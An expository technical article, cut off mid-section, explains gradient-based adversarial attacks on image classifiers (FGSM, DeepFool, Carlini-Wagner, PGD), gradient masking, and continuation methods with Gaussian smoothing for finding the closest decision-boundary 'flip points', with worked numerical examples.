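# Continuation and homotopy methods for finding adversarial examples

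## The smallest change that flips a label, and the gradient attacks that look for it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a different label. For example, an attacker can alter the pixels of a correctly classified photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier will then label it as something else, often with high confidence. To measure how robust a classifier is, we can look for the smallest such change, but finding it is a hard optimization problem.

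Continuation methods, also called homotopy methods, are techniques from numerical mathematics for problems like this. They solve an easier, smoothed version of the problem, then gradually turn it back into the original, correcting the solution at each step. Most work on adversarial examples instead uses attacks that follow the gradients of the original classifier, without smoothing it. These standard attacks are fast and often work very well, but they fail in characteristic ways, and continuation methods were introduced to the field to address those failures.

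### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values) and computes a score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the raw scores from the last layer are called logits. Most networks then apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. For example, logits of 8, 7 and 6 become softmax outputs of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it never changes the label.

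The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest class scores are equal. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call a point on this boundary a flip point. The flip point closest to an input gives the smallest change that can alter the input's label. It is a better target than the closest misclassified input, which strictly speaking does not exist, because there is always another misclassified input closer to the boundary.

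"Closest" depends on how one measures distance, and the literature uses three norms. The L0 norm counts the changed coordinates, the L2 norm is Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. If an attacker changes 100 pixels by 0.1 each, the change measures 100 in L0, 1 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly, but most attacks use one of the three.

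A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The attacks described below are all white-box.

When an attack finds an adversarial example, the distance to that example is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Failing to find one doesn't show that the boundary is farther away, because a better attack might have succeeded. A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

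### Two ways to pose the problem

Write zₖ(x) for the score of class k, and suppose the classifier puts x in class i. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary look for the closest flip point between i and another class j by solving

minimize ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to zᵢ(x̂) = zⱼ(x̂), and zᵢ(x̂) > zₖ(x̂) for every other class k.

The first constraint puts x̂ on the surface where the two classes tie, and the second ensures that no other class scores higher. For images, a further constraint keeps every pixel within its permitted range. Solving the problem for each j and keeping the solution nearest to the original input gives the closest flip point overall. An attack that seeks the smallest label-changing perturbation, using this formulation or a similar one, is called a minimum-norm attack.

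The alternative is to decide on the size of the perturbation beforehand and do as much damage as possible within it:

maximize L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss, which measures how badly the classifier does on y. L is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax output for the correct class. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses this fixed-budget attack as the inner part of a procedure that trains the network on the worst inputs the attack can find.

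With two classes and a perfect solver, the two formulations give the same information, because the smallest ε at which the second yields a wrong label is the distance the first returns. The choice between them matters in practice because real solvers are imperfect.

### The linear case

When the scores are linear, zₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ, the minimum-norm problem has an exact solution. The boundary between classes i and j is a flat plane, and the shortest way to a plane is perpendicular to it, along the direction wᵢ − wⱼ. A step of length d in that direction, taken toward the plane, shrinks the score margin zᵢ − zⱼ by d·‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂. The margin reaches zero at

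distance = (zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x)) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂,

the formula from which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start.

Take an input with two coordinates, x = (1, 1), and three classes:

- z₁ = 4x₁ + 4x₂, which is 8 at x
- z₂ = x₁ + 6, which is 7 at x
- z₃ = −x₁ − 8x₂ + 15, which is 6 at x

The classifier chooses class 1, with class 2 as runner-up. The margin over class 2 is 1 and the weight difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so the boundary with class 2 is 1/5 = 0.2 away. The margin over class 3 is larger, at 2, but the weight difference, (5, 12), has length 13, so that boundary is 2/13, or about 0.154, away. The closest flip point therefore lies toward class 3, at roughly (0.941, 0.858), where classes 1 and 3 both score 7.20 and class 2 scores 6.94. The distance to a boundary depends as much on how fast the margin shrinks as on how large it is.

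For other norms, only the denominator changes. For L∞, it is the sum of the absolute weight differences. These sums are 7 and 17 in the example, and class 3 is again nearer, at a distance of 2/17, or about 0.118.

The same formula gives an estimate for a neural network if the gradients of the scores at x replace the weights. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) compared this estimate with the distances to flip points they had computed for a 12-layer network that tells ships from planes. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 within 0.01 of the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more farther out. A single linear step therefore appears to be too inaccurate, at least for networks like this one, so an attack has to iterate unless a rough answer is enough.

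### The attacks of 2013 to 2018

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the minimum-norm problem for images: find the smallest r, in the L2 norm, such that x + r gets a chosen label l and remains a valid image. The label constraint is either met or not, so it gives an optimizer no measure of progress. They therefore replaced it with a penalty and minimized c·‖r‖ + L(x + r, l), searching over the weight c for the smallest change that reaches the label. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer that estimates curvature from successive gradients. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but neural networks are not convex, so the result is an approximation. On MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel were enough to make a network misclassify every digit. Random noise with a standard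 deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

The L-BFGS attack needs many gradients for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made do with one. They treated the loss as linear around x, and for a linear function the best use of an L∞ budget is to move every pixel by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

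x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It works because small changes to many pixels add up. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average size m, the score shifts by ε·m·n although no pixel changes by more than ε. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 the shift is 7.84. For logistic regression, which is linear up to its last step, FGSM finds exactly the perturbation within this limit that raises the loss most. With ε = 0.25, it raised such a model's error rate at telling 3s and 7s apart from 1.6% to 99%. The same ε gave a deeper network an error rate of 89.4%. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot adjust its direction when the loss curves, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets it failed to change the labels of a few images however large they made ε.

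DeepFool, their own attack, applies the linear formula repeatedly. At each step, the algorithm replaces each score with its linear approximation at the current point and jumps to the nearest boundary of the resulting linear classifier, stopping when the real label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to carry the point across the real boundary. With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding a zero of the score difference. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, DeepFool's changes to one network's inputs averaged 2.3% of the image's own L2 length and took 1.1 seconds each. The L-BFGS attack reached 2.4% in more than 50 seconds, and FGSM 12% in 0.18 seconds, though the comparison is a little unfair to FGSM, which limits the L∞ size of its changes. Newton's method may not find the nearest zero. Each jump is the shortest from the current point, but the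 total change need not be the shortest from x, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

Carlini and Wagner showed how much room that left. On their CIFAR-10 network DeepFool's changes averaged 0.85 in L2, while their own attack got by with 0.17. They had gone back to the penalty idea of 2013 and rebuilt most of its parts. For a target class t, their attack minimizes

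‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(max over k ≠ t of zₖ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ).

The function f measures how far the target's logit trails the highest of the others, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ, which they set to zero. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimize over w, because clipping the pixels creates flat spots where the optimizer can get stuck. If the weight c is too small, the attack rarely changes the label; if it is too large, gradient descent lowers f quickly but does little to reduce the distance. They therefore choose c with 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of gradient descent. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet photographs, their attacks always found an adversarial example, and the L0 and L2 changes were 2 to 10 times smaller than those from earlier attacks. The L2 and L∞ attacks were also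 typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. The L∞ version lowers a cap on the pixel changes in stages and starts each stage from the last solution, a kind of warm start that continuation methods also rely on.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the fixed-budget counterpart, and Mądry and colleagues made it the standard. It breaks the FGSM step into many small ones of size α and, after each, moves the point back into the permitted ball if it has strayed outside:

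xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))),

where Π is the projection onto the ball. The attack usually starts from a random point in the ball, and one can run it again from others. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. Newer minimum-norm attacks have appeared since 2018, but most of them still work with these ingredients.

### Where the search stalls

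Nonconvexity affects all of these attacks on neural networks. The decision boundary bends, so it can have several points that are each closer to x than the boundary points around them. A descent method ends up at one of these points and can't determine whether another is closer. The common remedy is to restart from random points, which Carlini and Wagner draw from a ball whose radius is the best distance so far. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found many separate maxima of the loss, about as far apart as random points in the ball and nearly equal in height. They considered this good news, which it is for a fixed-budget attack, since any high maximum will do. It is much less reassuring for finding the closest flip point, because these maxima don't show where the boundary comes closest to the center of the ball.

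Saturated scores cause a different failure, in which the attack never moves the point. Suppose we multiply every weight and bias in the three-class example by 200. The boundary does not move, so the closest flip point is still 0.154 away. But the logits at x are now 1,600, 1,400 and 1,200. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 1 and the others less than 10⁻⁸⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero. FGSM and PGD take the sign of that gradient, which is also zero, so the point stays where it is.

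Ordinary networks have a milder form of the same problem. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of the cross-entropy objective of 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A weight c large enough to get the optimizer moving is therefore about a million times too large when the optimizer reaches the adversarial example. They also tested the same objective on softmax outputs and on logits, using MNIST digits with random target classes. The softmax version found an adversarial example for 44% of the digits, and the logit version found one for all of them.

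Defensive distillation, a defense from that period, produced severe saturation. It trains a network with the logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, and omits the division when the network is in use. With T = 100, the sum of the logits' absolute values rose from an average of 5.8 to 482. Published attacks had succeeded 95% of the time before the defense and 0.5% after it. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure of L-BFGS, DeepFool and FGSM to gradients that were almost always zero. Their own attack, which works on logits, still succeeded on every image. On MNIST its average L2 change rose only from 1.76 to 2.2, so the boundary had hardly moved. Dividing the logits by T again made L-BFGS work again but not FGSM, and they could not explain why.

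Fixed-budget attacks are also limited by the choice of radius. On their ship-and-plane network, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary minimized the loss for the wrong label within an L2 radius of 0.5, a value they took from earlier work. For one image, the attack found an adversarial example at a distance of 0.494, although a flip point lay only 0.178 away. The straight line from the image to that adversarial example crossed the boundary well before its end, but the attack's objective does not reward a smaller change. Another image was 2.14 from its closest flip point, so the search within a radius of 0.5 had no solution. Distances to the boundary varied widely across the dataset, so no single radius would have suited most of the images. One can repeat a fixed-budget attack at many radii and keep the smallest that works, but each run can still get stuck in the ways already described.

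### Gradient masking

A model exhibits gradient masking when its gradients are zero, noisy or misleading even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Distillation is the standard example. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) also counts poor conditioning, where the loss curves far more sharply in some directions than in others and gradient steps make little progress. The paper stresses that a defender can mask gradients without intending to or even knowing it.

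*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference, all described as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some contained steps without a usable derivative, some randomized the input or the network so that each gradient was different, and some ran the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks adapted to each problem broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

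They also listed symptoms of masking that help readers judge a robustness claim. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and a black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack, which has strictly more information. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where gradients find none, and a large enough budget should bring the success rate to 100%. If a model violates one of these expectations, the likely explanation is that the attack is failing and the boundary is closer than it seems. The symptoms do not catch every case, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree.

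Gradient masking also affects defenses newer than those of 2018. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines masking as occurring when the local gradient does not usefully point toward the nearest adversarial examples. The defense preprocesses its inputs at random, and its loss surface was very spiky. Fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother, but a significant local minimum remained. Gradient attacks face both difficulties in general, since gradients can carry little information and the loss surface can have more than one local minimum.

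For layers without a usable derivative, Athalye and colleagues used a smooth stand-in to compute the gradient and kept the real layer to compute the classifier's output. When they used the stand-in for both, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and did not work at all against another, presumably because an input that fools the stand-in need not fool the classifier. A continuation method that starts from a smoothed surrogate, an easier and flatter version of the classifier, uses the surrogate for both the gradient and the output, so it starts by solving the wrong problem. It is still worth trying because the surrogate then changes gradually into the real classifier, and the solution moves along with it.

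## How continuation methods follow a path

Numerical analysts used continuation to solve systems of nonlinear equations long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Many solvers for F(x) = 0 never let the error ‖F(x)‖ grow from one step to the next. According to the NEOS Guide's *Homotopy Methods*, a page in an online optimization reference, this rule can trap them at a local minimum of the error where F(x) is not zero. Continuation methods are more likely to reach a solution from an arbitrary starting point, though they are usually slower.

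### The path and its differential equation

A homotopy places the system in a family

H(x, t) = 0, with t between 0 and 1,

where H(x, 0) = 0 is easy to solve and H(x, 1) is the original F(x). As t changes, the solution moves and traces out a path.

The implicit function theorem tells us when this works. Let Hₓ be the matrix of partial derivatives of H with respect to x, and suppose we know a solution at which Hₓ is invertible. Then every nearby t has exactly one solution x(t) close to the known one, and x(t) changes smoothly. Differentiating H(x(t), t) = 0 with respect to t gives

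Hₓ·dx/dt + Hₜ = 0, and therefore dx/dt = −Hₓ⁻¹Hₜ.

This is Davidenko's equation. A standard differential-equation solver could integrate it from t = 0 to t = 1, but its small errors would add up. Predictor–corrector methods remove the errors as they go, because every point on the path must also satisfy H(x, t) = 0. Each step has two parts:

- The predictor moves along the tangent, from x to x + Δt·dx/dt.
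- The corrector holds t at its new value and applies Newton's method, replacing x with x − Hₓ⁻¹H(x, t) until the equation holds.

A simple example with one unknown is the equation x³ − 3x = 6t − 3. At t = 0 its only real solution is x ≈ −2.104. Davidenko's equation becomes dx/dt = 2/(x² − 1), which is 0.584 at that point, so a step of Δt = 0.25 predicts x ≈ −1.958. One Newton correction gives −1.9424 and a second gives −1.9422, which is correct to four decimals.

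The simplest continuation methods skip the predictor and warm-start the corrector from the previous solution. Either way, the steps must be short enough for the corrector to start close to the path. If a step is too long, Newton's method may converge to a different solution or fail to converge.

### Turning points and arc length

Short steps do not always help. In the same example, dx/dt grows without limit as x approaches −1, which happens at t = 5/6. For larger t, the only solution is near x = 2. When we step from t = 0.8 to t = 0.85, the predictor gives −1.07, and the Newton corrector then moves to −0.80, −0.997 and −6.8. It may eventually reach, by chance, the solution near 2.

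The path itself has not ended at t = 5/6. It has a turning point there, where it starts to run backwards in t:

| x | −2.10 | −1.73 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 |

To follow it, we measure progress by arc length s, the distance traveled along the curve in the combined space of x and t. Both x and t are now functions of s, and the tangent (dx/ds, dt/ds) satisfies

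Hₓ·dx/ds + Hₜ·dt/ds = 0, with ‖dx/ds‖² + (dt/ds)² = 1.

The predictor takes a step of length Δs along this tangent. The corrector must now solve for t as well as x, so it needs one more equation, which usually requires the corrected point to lie Δs ahead of the old one in the tangent direction. Newton's method then uses a bordered matrix, which is Hₓ with Hₜ added as a column and the tangent added as a row. In the example, Hₓ = 3x² − 3 is zero at the turning point, but the bordered matrix has rows (0, −6) and (1, 0) and a determinant of 6, so the corrector works normally. Arc-length stepping follows the path back to t = 1/6, where the path turns again, and then on to x ≈ 2.10 at t = 1.

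Bifurcations are harder to handle because Hₓ and Hₜ together lose rank there, so several paths can cross and the tangent is no longer unique. *Probability-one* homotopy methods include a randomly chosen parameter in H, such as the starting point, so that the path avoids these crossings with probability one. *A Survey of Probability-One Homotopy Methods for Engineering Optimization* describes them as converging almost surely from an arbitrary start, but the underlying theorems require H to meet further conditions, including some that keep the path bounded.

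### The closest boundary point as a system of equations

To use this machinery on adversarial examples, we write the search for the closest flip point as a system of equations. Let g(x) = zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x) be the score difference between two classes, so that the boundary is the set where g = 0. At the boundary point closest to the input x₀ in the L2 norm, the line back to x₀ meets the boundary at a right angle. The difference x − x₀ is therefore a multiple of the gradient ∇g, and the closest point satisfies

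x − x₀ + μ∇g(x) = 0
g(x) = 0,

where the multiplier μ is an extra unknown. For an image with n pixels, this makes n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns. In a homotopy, g also depends on t, and the path consists of the pairs (x, μ) that solve the system for each t. The matrix of derivatives with respect to x and μ, which plays the part of Hₓ, is

J = [ I + μ∇²g, ∇g ; ∇gᵀ, 0 ],

with the semicolon separating its two rows of blocks and ∇²g standing for the matrix of second derivatives.

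J is singular if it sends some nonzero vector (v, w) to zero. The lower row then gives ∇g·v = 0, so v is tangent to the boundary. If ∇g is not zero, v cannot be zero, and multiplying the upper row by vᵀ gives vᵀv + μvᵀ∇²g v = 0. Differentiating g = 0 twice along the boundary shows that the left side equals ‖v‖²(1 − dκ), where d is the distance from x₀ to the boundary point and κ is the boundary's curvature in the direction v, positive if the boundary bends toward x₀. J is therefore singular when κ = 1/d for one of the boundary's principal directions. The radius of curvature in that direction then equals d, so x₀ is a center of curvature of the boundary.

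The simplest case is a circular boundary of radius r with x₀ at its center. All points on the circle are equally close to x₀, so the system has no isolated solution to follow. If x₀ is a short distance a from the center, exactly one point is closest, and 1 − dκ = a/r. When a = 0.01r, an error in the first equation can shift the computed point along the boundary by 100 times the size of the error.

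The point is a local minimum of the distance to x₀ if 1 − dκ is positive in every direction along the boundary, but if 1 − dκ is negative in some direction, there are closer boundary points nearby. If the boundary curls more tightly around x₀ as t rises, the path can therefore pass through a singular point, after which the tracked point still solves the equations but is no longer locally closest to x₀.

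J is also singular where ∇g = 0, and ∇g can be very close to zero in deep networks with saturated activations. The boundary moves at speed |gₜ|/‖∇g‖, where gₜ is the derivative of g with respect to t. Where the scores are flat, a small change in t can therefore move the boundary far. Limits on pixel values and the scores of other classes add inequality constraints, and the path has a corner wherever one of them starts or stops binding.

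### Ending at the wrong boundary point

A path can be smooth from beginning to end and still miss the closest flip point. Let x be a single number, let x₀ = 0, and let

g(x, t) = (x + 1 + 2t)(x − 2).

Suppose the input is at 0. As t rises from 0 to 1, one boundary moves from −1 to −3, while the other stays at 2. The method starts at −1, the closest boundary point at t = 0, and follows that boundary to −3. But after t = 1/2 the boundary at 2 is closer, and the method returns a distance of 3 when the correct answer is 2.

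The computation shows no sign of a problem. The determinant of J is −(3 + 2t)², which runs from −9 to −25 and never approaches zero, and a perfect corrector with tiny steps would give the same result. The distance of 3 is still a valid upper bound, as with any attack. We can't be sure that the path ends at the closest point unless we know that no other part of the boundary becomes closer along the way, and the equations near the path don't contain that information.

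### Jumping between paths

O'Leary, who later wrote the flip-point papers with Yousefzadeh, had already worked on these difficulties in general optimization. In *Homotopy Optimization Methods for Global Optimization*, Dunlavy and O'Leary (2005) proposed a method called HOM, which increases t in steps and at each step runs an ordinary local minimizer from the previous solution. HOM is not designed to stay on one path; if the path turns back or ends, the minimizer moves to another.

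In the cubic example, the equation sets the derivative of x⁴/4 − 3x²/2 − (6t − 3)x to zero. The lower branch of the path consists of local minima, which disappear at t = 5/6. A descent method at x = −1 then descends to the minimum near 2 and follows it to x ≈ 2.10, without retracing any values of t. The jump leads to the right solution here, but Dunlavy and O'Leary say that in general HOM is only guaranteed to find a local minimum. If its local minimizer always converges, HOM does reach the global minimum of a convex function with three continuous derivatives from almost every starting point, but every local minimum of a convex function is already a global one.

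Their second method, HOPE, follows several points at once. At each step it minimizes from the current points and from randomly perturbed copies of them, then keeps the best results, up to a fixed number. In the two-boundary example, HOPE could keep one point on each boundary, and choosing the nearer point at the end would give the correct answer.

They proved a bound on HOPE's chances of success for a simple version that draws one new point per step, uniformly from a bounded region, and keeps only the best. The global minimizer must be unique and isolated, and the steps must be short enough that a point in its basin (the set of starting points from which the local method reaches it) stays there. Near the end of the homotopy, the path leading to this minimizer consists of global minimizers of the intermediate problems. If its basin fills a fraction Vₖ of the region at step k of this last stretch,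 the probability that at least one point lands in the basin is

1 − (1 − Vₖ)(1 − Vₖ₊₁)…(1 − Vₘ),

where m is the final step. With a basin of 5% and 20 such steps, this comes to 64%. But 20 random starts on the original function would do equally well if its basin also filled 5%. Dunlavy and O'Leary draw the same conclusion: the homotopy is only worth using if the basin is larger, on average, in the intermediate problems than in the final one.

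Their tests gave mixed results. On five standard functions where a quasi-Newton method had missed the global minimum, HOM found it for one. HOPE found it for four in all ten runs, and for the fifth once they allowed larger perturbations. For one of those four, a single step in t was enough, which amounts to random search without a homotopy. On a 100-dimensional function with many local minima, the quasi-Newton method succeeded from 20 of 100 random starts, HOM with four steps from 43, and HOPE with two steps from 70. HOM and HOPE needed about the same number of function evaluations per success. On versions of this function with one to ten dimensions, however, HOPE with eight steps failed in 16 of 200 runs, while random restarts with the same budget failed in only 4. The function has an unusually wide basin around its global minimum, so these success rates may not hold for functions with narrower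 basins.

### Smoothing as a source of easy problems

In most of these tests, the easy problem was a quadratic bowl, ½‖x − a‖², blended linearly with the real function. The bowl's center a has no particular relation to the real minimum. Smoothing derives the easy problem from the function itself. Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, credit Blake and Zisserman's 1987 work in computer vision with establishing the idea and naming it *graduated non-convexity*.

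Gaussian smoothing replaces each value of a function f with an average over its surroundings:

fᵨ(x) = E[f(x + ρu)],

where u is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and ρ is the smoothing width. At ρ = 0 we have the original function, so the homotopy starts with a large ρ and lowers it to zero. The smoothed function obeys a form of the heat equation,

∂fᵨ/∂ρ = ρ·Δfᵨ,

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives in all coordinates. Raising ρ lowers peaks and fills valleys, in the way that heat spreads from hot places to cold ones. Fine detail disappears first, because smoothing multiplies a wave cos(kx) by e^(−k²ρ²/2), which shrinks very quickly for large k.

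For example, f(x) = x² + 2cos(5x) has several local minima. Its smoothed version is

fᵨ(x) = x² + ρ² + 2e^(−12.5ρ²)cos(5x),

which is convex once ρ exceeds about 0.51 and then has its only minimum at 0. When we lower ρ below that value, 0 becomes a local maximum and two minima branch off, one on each side. This is a bifurcation, and rounding errors can decide which branch an optimizer takes. In this case either will do, since the branches end at about −0.60 and 0.60, where f is equally low. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (2016) argues that such splits often come from a symmetry of the problem, so that the choice between branches makes no difference to the quality of the result.

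The same work gives a reason for preferring Gaussian averages to other kinds of smoothing. Ideally, the easy problem would be to minimize the function's convex envelope, the highest convex function that nowhere exceeds it, because every global minimizer of the function also minimizes the envelope. A nonlinear differential equation evolves the function toward this envelope, but it has no closed-form solution. Linearizing the equation produces the heat equation, whose solution is the original function smoothed with a Gaussian.

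This is only an approximation, and it can miss a narrow global minimum in favor of a wider one that is slightly higher. The wider minimum may be preferable in training because it is more stable. But an attack needs to find the narrow one, because a thin region of another class right next to the input determines the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy*, Gal, Wu Fung and Haber (2026) weight the averages exponentially toward points where the function is low.

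Smoothing the score difference g can also remove the boundary. For example, if g(x) = 1 − 2e^(−x²/2), a second class occupies the interval between about −1.18 and 1.18. With smoothing width ρ, the lowest value of the smoothed g is 1 − 2/√(1 + ρ²), which is positive for every ρ above √3, or about 1.73. A method that starts above that width has no flip point to follow, so the starting width must make the problem smooth enough to solve without removing its solution.

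If ρ falls too fast, the optimizer can lose the path and converge to the wrong stationary point, and if it falls too slowly, the method wastes computation. In *Gaussian Homotopy Optimization with Predictor–Corrector Path Tracking and Deterministic Sampling*, Luo, Walker and Hanebeck apply Davidenko's equation to the gradient of fᵨ and choose the steps by arc length. On two-dimensional test functions, their method needed fewer function evaluations than ordinary smoothing with a fixed schedule and was about as reliable. But it cannot follow the path around a turning point, because they fix the sign of the step so that ρ always decreases. This does no harm with a single variable, because lowering ρ never destroys a minimum of a Gaussian-smoothed function. With two or more variables, however, minima can vanish as ρ falls.

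### What the guarantees require

Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, bounded the value that the method can end with. They assume that the path exists and runs continuously from the minimizer of the heavily smoothed function to ρ = 0. An invertible matrix of second derivatives everywhere along the path would ensure this. The function must also have a well-defined Fourier transform, which breaks it down into waves. If the path starts at width ρ₁, its value at any smaller width ρ satisfies

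fᵨ(x(ρ)) ≤ w·fᵨ₁(x(ρ₁)) + c(1 − w)√α(ρ),

where w = ((ρ² + ζ)/(ρ₁² + ζ))^p. The constants c, p and ζ do not depend on f. The quantity α, which they call the optimization complexity, grows with the strength of the high-frequency waves in f, so the guarantee is better for smoother functions. For a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps, one can compute α exactly and so obtain the bound without running the method. But the bound limits only the final value and does not show that the method reaches the global minimum. Hazan and colleagues also point out that its precision depends on f and cannot be made arbitrarily fine.

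Hazan and colleagues did prove convergence to the global minimum, under much stronger conditions. They average uniformly over a ball of radius δ instead of using a Gaussian, and they call a function *σ-nice* if it has two properties for every δ:

- When δ is halved, the smoothed function has a minimizer within δ/2 of the old one.
- Within a distance of 3δ of its minimizer, the smoothed function is σ-strongly convex, which means that it rises above each of its tangent planes by at least σ/2 times the squared distance.

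The algorithm minimizes at one value of δ, halves δ and continues from the result. The proof bounds the distance from the current point to the next minimizer. If δ is the new, halved radius, the optimizer's error adds at most δ/2 and the minimizer's move at most δ. Each stage therefore starts within 1.5δ of its minimizer, well inside the region where the function is strongly convex. If f is σ-nice and has bounded slope, the algorithm comes within ε of the global minimum with any chosen probability below one. The number of gradient steps this takes grows as 1/(σ²ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. If only function values are available, the number grows as d²/(σ²ε⁴), where d is the number of variables.

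Checking these conditions for a neural network would require knowing the minimizers of its smoothed loss at every scale. Hazan and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by training a network with 30 hidden units on MNIST digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent stalled in a narrow valley of the loss. The valley remained after smoothing with δ = 3 but disappeared with δ = 7, and the smoothed gradient then pointed toward the best weights they had found. Training that started with δ = 7 and then reduced δ reached a much better solution than ordinary training. This suggests that smoothing can help in practice, but slices of one small network's loss do not establish that the loss is σ-nice.

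Later work has loosened the conditions. *Stochastic Variance Reduction Gradient for a Non-convex Problem Using Graduated Optimization* (2017) considers them so strong that they limit the method's use, and allows the smoothing to shrink by less than half at each stage. *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* (2023) drops local strong convexity but still requires the smoothed function to have exactly one stationary point in the relevant region.

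These guarantees all apply to minimizing a function without the constraint g(x) = 0. In the closest-flip-point problem, the squared distance is already convex and the constraint causes the difficulty, so the theorems don't apply directly. They more closely fit the penalty form that Carlini and Wagner use, but someone would have to show that a network's scores meet the conditions before applying them.

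### Smoothing an activation exactly

Computing fᵨ generally requires averaging over a space with as many dimensions as the input, and most methods estimate the average by sampling. Some functions have an exact formula for the average, including the error function, erf, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. A network can use erf(c/s) as its activation, the function that each neuron applies to its incoming signal c. A small activation width s makes this function nearly a step, and a large s makes it nearly a straight line over the range of typical signals.

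Smoothing erf(c/s) over c with width ρ gives

erf(c/√(s² + 2ρ²)).

This holds because erf(c/s) is already a smoothed step, the average of sign(c + noise) over Gaussian noise with variance s²/2. Smoothing it again adds independent noise of variance ρ², so the total variance is (s² + 2ρ²)/2 and the new width is √(s² + 2ρ²). With s = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the width increases to 1.42 and the steepest slope falls from 11.3 to 0.80. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* also lists exact formulas for the sign function and the ReLU, and an approximate one for tanh.

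For a neuron in the first layer, the formula also gives the effect of smoothing over the network's input. If the incoming signal is w·x + b, noise of width ρ in x becomes noise of width ρ‖w‖ in c, and the new activation width is √(s² + 2ρ²‖w‖²). The formula is not exact for deeper neurons, because their incoming signals have already passed through nonlinear activations and the noise is no longer Gaussian. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion*, which smooths over the weights during training, obtains an exact formula by treating each neuron's output as a separate variable and penalizing any mismatch between layers. This adds too many variables to be practical, so the paper's final method is an approximation. In a preliminary test with ten hidden units, the method learned to add two marked numbers in a sequence to an error of about 0.02 in about 20 passes through the data, compared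 with about 90 for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Widening the activations in every layer also produces a flatter network that returns to the original as the widths shrink, but this network is not the Gaussian average of the original, so theorems about Gaussian smoothing do not automatically apply to it.

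## From a smoothed network to the trained one

The 2019 homotopy of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary finds closest flip points by widening a network's activations and then narrowing them again. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020) write in *Deep learning interpretation* that the homotopy is meant to overcome vanishing and exploding gradients and to find a feasible solution, a point that satisfies the flip-point constraints. In the homotopy, Algorithm A2 builds an easier network in which the input itself is a flip point, and Algorithm A1 then changes this network back into the trained one in a few steps.

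### How input gradients vanish and explode

Every hidden neuron in these networks applies erf(c/s) to its incoming signal c. All neurons in a layer share one activation width s, which training adjusts along with the weights and biases. The last layer has no erf and produces the logits. The networks in the first experiments had 12 hidden layers with between 5 and 500 neurons each.

The slope of a neuron's output with respect to its signal is

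2/(s√π) · e^(−(c/s)²).

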